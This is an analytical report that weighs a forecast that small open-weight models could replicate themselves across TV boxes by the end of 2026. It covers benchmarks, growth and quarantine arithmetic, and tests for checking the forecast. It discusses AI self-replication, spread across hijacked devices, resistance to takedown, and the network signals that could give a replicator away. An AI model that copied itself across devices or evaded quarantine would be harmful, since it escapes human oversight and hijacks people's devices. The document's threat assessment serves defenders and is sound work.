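Falling prices, a third possible source of evidence, can't be used to forecast how long small models will take to catch up, because smaller models are only one reason why prices fall. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. But some price cuts may come from running a large model more efficiently. Z.ai says it cut GLM-5.2's calculation per token by a factor of 2.9 at a context length of a million tokens. The model also generates text faster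 because a small draft model proposes several tokens at once for the main model to accept or reject. Both changes can make GLM-5.2 cheaper to run without making its weights small enough to fit on a TV box.

Long trends in model ability are also hard to measure. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to use one set of benchmarks for all past models, because each benchmark suits only the models of its era. Most older models score near zero on a test that is hard enough for today's models, and today's models score near the maximum on a test that suited older ones. When scores bunch together at either end, the slope of the trend depends more on the test than on the models. The paper compares open models with closed ones, but the objection applies equally to small and large models. It weakens a forecast of a few months less than one of several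 years, because the models being compared belong to the same era.

### Equal scores, unequal reliability

A small model with the same general score as GLM-5.2 might still be worse at replicating itself. In the Fudan tests of 32 models, success at self-replication correlated at 0.69 with scores on a general test of ability. The general score therefore accounted for about half of the variation in success between models (0.69² ≈ 0.48), and the rest came from other differences, including chance.

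A general score is also too coarse to show whether a model is reliable enough to complete a long sequence of steps. Filling the eight devices in Anthropic's test takes 28 successful stages. If the stages are independent and the agent never retries, it needs a success rate of 99.2% at each stage to complete 80% of trials, and 97.6% to complete half of them. Hardly any general test could detect a difference of 1.6 percentage points between two models. Retrying lowers the required rates, but then the result depends on whether the model can detect its own failures, which a general score may also miss.

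There is reason to expect GLM-5.2 to do better at replication than its general score suggests. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* describes it as a model designed for coding and long-running agentic jobs, and reports that it came close to the leading closed models on several tests of agents. Spreading across eight devices is that sort of job, since the agent has to keep track of a long record of commands and errors. Z.ai built the model to handle up to a million tokens of context. A small model that earned the same 51 points mainly by answering difficult questions would have different strengths.

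The threshold could also be lower than GLM-5.2's level. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model in the test to complete the sequence, so the ability required lies somewhere between that of the best open-weight model that failed and that of GLM-5.2. If a somewhat weaker model could have succeeded, small models could complete the test before they match GLM-5.2 in general. Zhou and Freeman sensibly chose a level that was known to be enough, but nobody has shown that a model needs to be that capable.

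These two errors have opposite effects, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Repeating the eight-device test with several models just below GLM-5.2 would help locate the threshold. It would also show whether the models that complete the sequence are those with the highest general scores or those trained for long jobs.

### Models that learn by imitation

Developers often improve small models by training them to imitate larger ones, a method called distillation. The larger model, or teacher, writes out solutions to many problems. The developer then trains the smaller model, or student, to predict the teacher's text, so the student learns the teacher's methods as well as its answers. This is much easier than finding the solutions from scratch, and is one reason small models have improved so quickly.

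A student's ability can be narrower than its scores suggest. It learns most about the kinds of problem that the teacher's solutions cover, and developers naturally choose problems like those in well-known benchmarks. Few of these involve getting a model to run on an obscure TV box. The student also has fewer parameters to store facts, such as which version of a program works with which processor. Guan and colleagues blamed a similar lack of knowledge for the weakness of small models.

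Anthropic's hardware test partly supports both sides. Qwen3.5-9B handled a lot of variety, but when it got stuck it often could not form a useful question for a stronger model. A student model that had fully learned how an expert diagnoses problems presumably could have. If this weakness is common among small models, they will catch up with GLM-5.2 on benchmarks sooner than on unfamiliar devices.

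Developers can reduce this weakness by training the small model to imitate recordings of a larger agent at work, including its mistakes and how it recovered from them, rather than finished answers. They can also let the small model practise on real command-line tasks and reward it when the result works. Lambert mentioned his new paper on open recipes for training such agents by reinforcement learning, which was published on the same day as his article about GLM-5.2.

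### Why progress could be slower

Zhou and Freeman's forecast depends on small models continuing to improve at their historical rate. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic acknowledges that the exponential trends in AI may turn out to be S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten. It thinks this is unlikely because every capability it can measure has followed the same curve, which has not yet begun to flatten.

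That reply is weaker for small models. Developers can make a frontier model larger when other improvements run out, but they cannot take a small model past the limit of 30 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, all its knowledge must fit in 15 GB. There must be some level of ability that no model of this size can reach. Nobody knows where it is, but the rapid gains of recent years suggest that developers have not reached it yet. The limit would probably show first in tasks that require many facts, such as installing software on unfamiliar hardware.

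Some of the past gains may also be hard to repeat. Teaching a small model to reason at length before it answers brings a large improvement the first time. Repeating that improvement requires longer and longer answers, which take more time and memory. A trend line drawn through the period of the first improvement would then be too steep to predict later progress.

### Why progress could be faster

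By November 2026 there was good evidence that progress in frontier AI had sped up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic that found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted.

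If small models sped up similarly, the dates would be considerably earlier, because the lag is the gap in ability divided by the speed at which small models close it. A gap that would have taken 12 months to close at the old pace, until June 2027, would take six months at twice that pace and close in mid-December 2026. At 1.3 times the old pace, it would close in late March 2027. A forecast based on the historical rate could therefore give a date that is too late.

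It is uncertain how much of the acceleration reaches small open-weight models. METR thinks most of it probably comes from AI systems doing AI research, which first benefits the companies with the strongest systems. Google could pass the benefit on, since it develops both frontier models and the small Gemma models. Other developers can train their small models with better teacher models. By August, Cloutier and colleagues had described two newer open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, as capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks that had driven Anthropic's revenue growth. Either would be a stronger teacher than GLM-5.2.

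New designs may also get more out of the same memory. In November the company Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model that Artificial Analysis describes as a "looped transformer". Such a model passes each token through the same layers several times, so it can do more calculation without storing more parameters. This would help on a TV box, which has little memory, but the extra calculation would be slow on its weak processor. Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis considered that very good for the number of parameters the model uses at a time, but it is far below GLM-5.2's 51, even allowing for changes in the index since June.

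Better scaffolds could also bring the date forward without any new model. A trend in the models alone leaves out this progress, unless scaffolds improved at a similar rate while the forecaster was measuring the trend.

The gap was already small, so errors in the pace matter less than they would in a longer forecast. If small models were on course on 12 October to reach GLM-5.2's level in 80 days, they would get there on 21 November at twice the expected pace, on 21 March 2027 at half the expected pace, and by the end of August 2027 at a quarter of it. A mistake about the threshold could matter more, because a small model might reach GLM-5.2's general score on schedule and still fail to fill eight devices.

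## Would a capable small model spread, and could it be stopped?

A small model as capable as GLM-5.2 could complete every step of replication under the easy conditions of Anthropic's test, where the devices required no login. It might still fail to spread on real devices, because spreading would depend as much on how long its copies lasted as on how well it could make them. The test counted the devices that the agent reached, and no owner or internet provider was trying to remove the copies.

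### The condition for growth

A replicator spreads only if each copy makes, on average, more than one further copy before somebody removes it. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, or R0, when they study infections. If 1,000 copies make 0.8 further copies each, the next generation has 800 and the tenth has about 100. If they make 1.2 each, the tenth generation has about 6,200. According to 量子位, defenders aim to push the number below 1, after which the worm dies out without anyone having to find every copy.

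A replicator doesn't need to be reliable to meet this condition if each failure takes little time. An ordinary worm that gets into one device in 100 can grow quickly because it can try thousands of devices in a short time. But a model running on cheap hardware, at the speed of Anthropic's 15 TV boxes, would need days for one installation, and a copy might get only a few attempts before it disappeared.

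### Three weeks or nine

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on cheap devices to be slow, "with a doubling time of days". Stanciuc gives their estimate as a day or more per copy. A replicator that starts on one device needs 21 doublings to pass two million devices (2²¹ = 2,097,152). That takes three weeks if the number doubles every day, and nine weeks if it doubles every three days.

If each copy needs 15 boxes, two million boxes would hold about 133,000 copies, and a single copy could reach that number in 17 doublings. If each doubling took as long as one installation, which 虎嗅网 puts at 71 to 150 hours, the spread would take between seven and fifteen weeks.

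Ordinary malware spreads much faster. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) found that Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours. A replicator that started from one copy and doubled every three days would need 48 days to reach that number.

Slow growth gives defenders time, but most of that time passes while the replicator is still small. Six weeks into the nine-week example, it would have about 16,000 devices, less than 1% of the final number. Early on, it might not stand out from other malware. Stanciuc mentions a Chinese state-linked network that took over 1,500 routers and other devices earlier in 2026, a size the replicator would reach after about a month. Defenders who waited until the numbers looked alarming would have only a few doublings left to act.

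But no worm keeps doubling at the same rate. Mirai peaked at about 600,000 infections and stayed at 200,000 to 300,000 for much of its life. Growth slows partly because vulnerable devices run out. Once a worm has infected half of them, half of the vulnerable devices it finds are already infected. This would slow a replicator later than it slows an ordinary worm, because a replicator would spend most of its time on installation, so a longer search would add little to the total. Growth also slows because owners restart or unplug their devices, manufacturers issue fixes, and internet providers block traffic. Nine weeks is long enough for much of this to happen, so the doubling example is better read as the fastest plausible course at a given speed than as a prediction.

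### What two million boxes could do

The figure of two million comes from the Kimwolf botnet. According to 量子位, Zhou and Freeman calculated that a replicator with a network of that size could divide the devices into groups of 15 and run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model they had put on their own boxes.

量子位 adds that the copies would together produce 80,000 tokens per second. At the measured speed of 0.39 tokens per second, 133,000 copies would produce only about 52,000. To reach 80,000, each copy would have to run at 0.6 tokens per second, about 50% faster than the real boxes ran. A group could perhaps manage that by working on more than one text at a time, but 量子位 doesn't explain its figure.

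Both 量子位 and Stanciuc equate the whole network with about 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. If 40 chips correspond to 80,000 tokens per second, the lower figure of 52,000 corresponds to about 26, so 40 is best treated as a maximum.

Even the maximum computing power is small. Matching one H100 would take 50,000 boxes, which would cost $2.75 million at the price the researchers paid. If renting an H100 cost $3 an hour, a criminal could rent as much computing power as the entire network has for less than $3,000 a day, without breaking into anything. Computing power alone is therefore a poor reason to build such a replicator.

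The estimate also optimistically assumes that all two million devices are switched on, have enough memory, and work in groups. 量子位 notes that Kimwolf's devices included cheap routers, which usually have much less memory than a TV box. Most groups would also have to connect boxes in different homes, and data takes longer to travel between homes than across one room. If each of the 15 hand-overs added 50 milliseconds, the speed would fall from 0.39 to about 0.30 tokens per second.

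At the measured speed, one copy would write about 34,000 tokens (roughly 25,000 words) a day, and all the copies together would write about 4.5 billion. The network would be too slow for any job that needs a quick answer, but better suited to large numbers of small, separate jobs that can each take an hour, such as writing fraudulent messages.

### Quarantine

Stanciuc reports that internet providers could quarantine infected customers. There is good evidence that this works on ordinary IoT malware. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues studied 220 of a provider's customers whose devices were infected with Mirai. The provider cut some off from most of the internet and showed them a page explaining how to clean the device. It emailed others and did not notify the rest.

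Within 14 days, 92% of the quarantined customers were free of the infection, compared with 74% of those who were not notified. Email made no observable difference. The groups were small, so the percentages are rough. Many customers lost the infection without being notified because Mirai stayed only in a device's working memory and disappeared when the owner restarted the device.

These results can be used to estimate whether quarantine could stop a replicator. Suppose that copies disappear at a steady rate, that each copy occupies one device, and that every installation succeeds. If a share *s* of the copies survive long enough to make one new copy, each copy makes *s* + *s*² + *s*³ + … = *s*/(1 − *s*) further copies on average. The number of copies grows only if this average is above 1, which requires more than half of the copies to survive long enough to make the next one.

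| Time needed to make one copy | Further copies per copy, no notification | Further copies per copy, with quarantine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 9.9 | 5.1 |
| 3 days | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 6 days | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Quarantine cuts the number by about half or more in every row, but stops the spread only in the last. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how fast the replicator copies itself. A replicator that needed six days for each copy would barely spread if people responded as they did to Mirai, and would die out under quarantine. One that needed a single day would keep spreading in both cases.

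Unreliable installation lowers these numbers further. In Anthropic's test with inherited notes, a small model succeeded in 45% of its attempts at first and in 84% in its best generation. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, a replicator that needed three days per attempt would make 0.6 further copies under quarantine at the 45% rate and 1.2 at the 84% rate. A fairly modest improvement in the model could therefore determine whether it spread.

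In the six-day case, quarantine could work without every provider taking part. The average falls below 1 once quarantine covers about 36% of the infected devices, assuming that the replicator spreads evenly among providers. In the three-day case, with every installation successful, even full coverage would not bring the average below 1.

A copy spread over 15 boxes would be much more fragile than the table implies. If the boxes dropped out at the rate Mirai infections disappeared without notification, the group would lose one about every 17 hours, and all 15 would last three days only about 1% of the time. Unless the group could keep finding replacements, it would seldom finish a single installation.

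The estimates could also be too favourable to defenders. A replicator that survived a restart would last longer than Mirai did, which would raise the numbers in the middle column most. Providers must notice an infection before quarantine can begin, and the table leaves out that delay. Mirai was easy to notice because infected devices constantly scanned the internet for new victims.

### Large files and weak passwords

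A weight-based replicator would have to move its model, which could also make it conspicuous. The 26-billion-parameter model takes up about 13 GB, while an ordinary IoT worm is usually smaller than a photograph. A TV box receives gigabytes whenever somebody watches a film, so 量子位 is too confident in expecting providers' monitoring systems to spot one that starts moving gigabytes. Stanciuc suggests a better signal, large files passing between devices that don't normally communicate. Few TV boxes have any reason to send several gigabytes to a box in a stranger's home.

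If a replicator downloaded its weights from a public site instead, its traffic would look more like an ordinary download, but the site's operator could notice the requests and refuse them. One site's refusal might not stop the replicator, because other sites may host the same open-weight model.

Governments and manufacturers can also reduce the number of devices that a replicator could enter. 量子位 cites a British law against weak default passwords as a recent example, though the law, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, has applied these rules since April 2024. Each consumer product must have its own password or let the user choose one, which removes the weakness that made Mirai possible. The manufacturer must also state how long it will provide security updates.

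The law helps less with the devices in Anthropic's forecast. It does not cover products that people bought before it took effect, and it is hard to enforce against overseas sellers of off-brand boxes. A rule about passwords may also do little for devices that require no password, like the imitation devices in Anthropic's test. Owners replace TV boxes every few years, so the benefit will grow, but most of it will come after the end of 2026.

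### Botnets and adaptable models

Bonifacic regards the threat as less novel than it seems, and most of the defences are indeed familiar. Quarantine, better passwords and security updates were already standard against IoT botnets, and a replicator would use the same neglected devices. 虎嗅网 stresses that a model would still need a flaw, a stolen login or some other way in to take control of a device.

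Zhou and Freeman's main reply is that a replicator could figure out unfamiliar devices on its own. 虎嗅网 says this would lower costs, because programmers may have to rewrite ordinary malware for new hardware or software, whereas a model could change its approach after seeing an error.

This advantage is smaller than it sounds for getting a program to run. Mirai was a small program, and preparing versions of it for several kinds of processor was enough to infect hundreds of thousands of devices. A replicator is harder to install because it has to set up a language model on each machine, so most of the adaptability in Anthropic's hardware test went into solving a problem that ordinary malware doesn't have.

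Adaptability would help more after owners have fixed the flaws that an ordinary worm exploits, when a worm would need to find a new way in. The best evidence for this is the experimental worm that Guan and colleagues built, but it had powerful GPUs, and every target had at least one planted flaw. Anthropic's eight-device test provides no evidence on this because there was nothing to break into.

Ordinary botnets can also adapt, because people run them. When a provider blocks a botnet, its operators can write a new version and send it to every infected device within hours. Each copy of a replicator would have to work out a solution at 0.39 tokens per second or wait to receive one from another copy. An ordinary botnet would probably adapt faster while its operators remained free, but a replicator could keep adapting after the police had arrested whoever released it.

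Malware with no central point to shut off is not entirely new either. The Ars Technica report, excerpted by the news aggregator IPv6.net, describes the possible malware as "more resistant to takedown", but some older worms were also very resistant. Conficker, a Windows worm from 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of computers more than ten years later, although nobody was directing it. By then it did little harm because it could not gain new abilities.

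A replicator that had stopped growing could also take a long time to disappear. In the six-day case with quarantine, the number of copies would halve about every 11 days, so 133,000 copies would take roughly six months to fall to one. During that time, each remaining copy could still look for a way around the defences, though a copy running on a group of TV boxes would have only about 25,000 words a day for this.

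## How can the forecast be checked, and what is known so far?

The part of Anthropic's forecast with an end-of-2026 deadline concerns what small models can do in a simplified test, so it could come true even if no self-replicating model spreads. Anyone checking it needs test results and has to decide which results would count.

### Three tests

| Test | What a model with 30B parameters or fewer would have to do | Due by 31 December? |
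|---|---|---|
| Score | Match GLM-5.2 on the measure behind Anthropic's trend | Only on a lenient reading |
| Eight devices | Complete Anthropic's eight-device test about as reliably as GLM-5.2 | Yes |
| Ordinary security | Replicate across devices with ordinary protection | No |

In Zhou and Freeman's forecast, "this capability level" most naturally means the ability to replicate end to end. If so, they committed to the eight-device test, and a matching score would only be a sign that a small model might pass it.

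Nolan wrote that a small model "could match GLM-5.2", which also fits the score test. The article by 量子位 contains both versions. It first says that small models might be able to replicate end to end by the end of the year, and later that they would reach GLM-5.2's present level. It adds that they would need no help from a large model in the cloud. That goes further than the forecast, since a small model could pass the eight-device test while running on an outside server, as GLM-5.2 did.

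In the post, Anthropic does not predict that small models will get past ordinary security by the end of 2026. The forecast for that date could still be correct if a small model failed to get into a password-protected TV box in January 2027.

The score and eight-device tests can give different answers:

| Score test | Eight-device test | Verdict on the dated forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | Passed | Right |
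| Passed | Failed | Wrong, because the score was a poor guide to replication |
| Failed | Passed | Right, because replication needed less general ability than GLM-5.2 has |
| Failed | Failed | Wrong about the date, though the condition about the rate of progress may also have failed |
| Passed | Not run | More likely to be right, but unconfirmed |
| Failed | Not run | Less likely to be right, but not refuted |

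A general benchmark can therefore settle only the score test, and only if Zhou and Freeman used that benchmark for their trend.

### Which models count

The limit of 30 billion parameters should apply to all the parameters a model stores, not just those it uses for each token. The two counts can differ greatly. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model*). The forecast's limit is only about a twenty-fifth of GLM-5.2's full size.

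The weights must also be available by the deadline, because the argument for worrying about small models depends on anyone being able to download them. A small model announced in December and released in January should therefore count as a narrow miss. A model can be ranked as open-weight before its release, as in late October, when Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models although its developer had not yet released the weights.

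A developer could also train a small model specifically for the eight-device test. Such a model would satisfy the wording of the forecast, but it would be poor evidence for the trend of general improvement in small models.

### Comparing scores fairly

Scores from June and December on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an obvious substitute for Anthropic's measure, are not directly comparable. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June on version 4.1, but Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests on 27 October (*Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*, 2026). The top open-weight model on the new version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, so GLM-5.2 presumably scores no more than that. A small model that scored 46 on version 5 would look five points worse than GLM-5.2 did in June, although it had presumably done at least as well.

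The same announcement reports that the best open-weight model trails the best closed model by 12 points on the new version of the index, up from 3 on the old one. One possible reason is that 60% of the index now rests on private test sets or answers that developers have not seen. If open-weight developers had tuned their models more heavily to public benchmarks, their scores would fall when the questions became private. In that case, the new version would be a better guide to the forecast, because small models that imitate larger ones on familiar problems may do worse on unfamiliar devices.

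Even a fair comparison on version 5 would give only a rough idea of whether a model can replicate. A quarter of the index is two sets of command-line tasks, the part most like installing software on another machine. Another quarter is general questions, many of which test factual knowledge, a weak point of small models. If a small model matched GLM-5.2 on everything else but scored 20 points lower on the general questions, its total would be five points lower, although it might be just as good at replication.

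Scores on command-line tasks alone would be more relevant. GLM-5.2 completed 78% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of this kind, 16 percentage points more than its predecessor, GLM-5.1. The new index uses Terminal-Bench 4.0, so a checker would again have to run both models on the same version. Artificial Analysis has also launched a Progress Index, which places models from different periods on one continuous scale. It would suit a comparison between a June model and a December one, but it still measures general ability.

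### Running the eight-device test again

Anthropic is best placed to repeat the eight-device test because it has the original software and instructions. An outside group could build a similar network, but it would also have to run GLM-5.2 on that network for comparison. Otherwise, a small model might spread to all eight devices only because the network was easier or the scaffold was better. Anyone with enough hardware can make this comparison because GLM-5.2 has open weights.

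Twenty trials would test a small model much better than five. If a model had to fill all eight devices in at least 14 of 20 trials to pass, one with a true success rate of 80% would pass 91% of the time, and one with a true rate of 50% would pass only 6% of the time. GLM-5.2 would also need about 20 trials, because its 80% success rate comes from five.

It takes fewer trials to show that a particular model falls short. A model as reliable as GLM-5.2 appeared to be would fail five trials in a row only about once in 3,000 attempts, and a model with a 50% success rate would do so about once in 32. Five straight failures would therefore be strong evidence against that model with that scaffold. They would not refute the forecast, which would be correct if even one small model succeeded. Checking the forecast would require testing the strongest small models released before the deadline, particularly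 those trained for long computer tasks.

Testing many models creates the opposite problem, because one may do well by luck. If researchers gave ten models five trials each, and every model had a true success rate of 50%, there would be an 87% chance that at least one model completed four or more trials. The researchers could correct for this by giving the best model a fresh set of trials and ignoring its first results.

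A single success also should not count as a match for GLM-5.2. A model that fills all eight devices in only 5% of trials has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 trials. One success would be notable because it would show that a small model can complete the sequence, but GLM-5.2 completed it much more reliably.

Other replication tests cannot replace this one. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in Palisade's tests in May, five months before Zhou and Freeman made the forecast, so if that result counted, the forecast would already have been met when they made it. The result is more relevant to the ordinary-security test, because the model had to break into its target, although the target was easy to break into.

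### The evidence since 12 October

None of the small models Zhou and Freeman tried had passed the eight-device test by 12 October. A later pass would require a new model, a better scaffold, or an existing model they had not tried.

The home trial that Saxton published ten days later did not require the model to copy itself, so it did not repeat Anthropic's test. It also used a Gemma 3 model, which is older than the Gemma 4 model on Anthropic's TV boxes, so the model's mistakes are not evidence of how much small models had improved since the forecast.

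The index results of 27 October cover the leading open-weight models of any size. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 led among the models people could already download. The forecast is about models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, so a high score for GLM-5.3 does not count towards it.

Inkling 2 Mini's November score was far below GLM-5.2's, but another small model could do better.

These results leave the forecast unconfirmed in early December. That could still change before the end of the year, because models can improve a great deal in one release. GLM-5.2 scored 11 points higher than GLM-5.1, a model of the same size, on the same version of the index. A small model would probably need a larger jump than that to meet the forecast, unless one released since October was already close.

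### What silence would mean

If nobody has published an eight-device result for the newest small models by 31 December, the forecast will be untested rather than refuted, because a model could have the ability for weeks before anyone checks.

If no success has been published by the deadline, how much that counts against the forecast depends on how likely a success was to be published by then. Suppose someone gives the forecast a 50% chance of being right. If a success had only a 20% chance of being published by the deadline, the lack of a published success should lower that estimate to 44%. If it had an 80% chance, the estimate should fall to 17%. These figures are illustrative, but the 20% figure seems more realistic for a model released in late December, since researchers need time to set up the network, run the trials and write up the results.

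Researchers may also have good reasons to keep a success quiet. If they named a small model that can replicate, criminals would know which one to download. Guan and colleagues withheld the name and size of the model in their experimental worm. A company that found a capable small model might warn the model's developer privately or publish only a general description, which would make the forecast harder for outsiders to judge.

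A test run after the deadline can still settle the question, because a model's weights do not change after release. If researchers in March 2027 test a model released on 20 December and find that it matches GLM-5.2, the forecast was right about the date. They would have to use software available in December, since a scaffold from March might add an ability that nobody could have got from the model at the deadline. If the forecast was wrong, they could also test models from January and February to find out how far off it was.

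Anthropic could make such a check much easier by publishing the scores, release dates and number of trials for each model behind its trend. Readers could then see whether the rate of improvement continued after October. If it did and small models still failed the eight-device test, Zhou and Freeman could not attribute the failure to slower progress.

### What would count as a real-world case

Zhou and Freeman wrote in October 2026 that no full rogue replicator existed yet. A confirmed case outside a laboratory would go well beyond their forecast for the end of the year, but finding AI on an infected device would not be enough to confirm one.

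Two kinds of attack could use AI without being weight-based replicators, because no model on the infected device would do the spreading. In one, a program would spread by ordinary means and send questions to a model on a company's servers, and the company could cut off its access. In the other, criminals would take over TV boxes and install a model on them by hand, much as Anthropic's researchers did with their own boxes.

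To confirm the forecast, investigators would have to find a model's weights running on hijacked devices and show that this model directed the next copy. The clearest check would be to move some infected devices to an isolated network and see whether the copying continued without an outside server. Investigators would also need to identify the model, because a replicator that used GLM-5.2 on stolen data-centre chips would be a serious incident but would not show that a small model could do the same.

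The forecast could take a while to confirm. If someone released a replicator on 1 December and the number of copies doubled every three days, it would be on only about 1,000 devices at the end of the month, and it might be well into 2027 before anyone examined an infected device.
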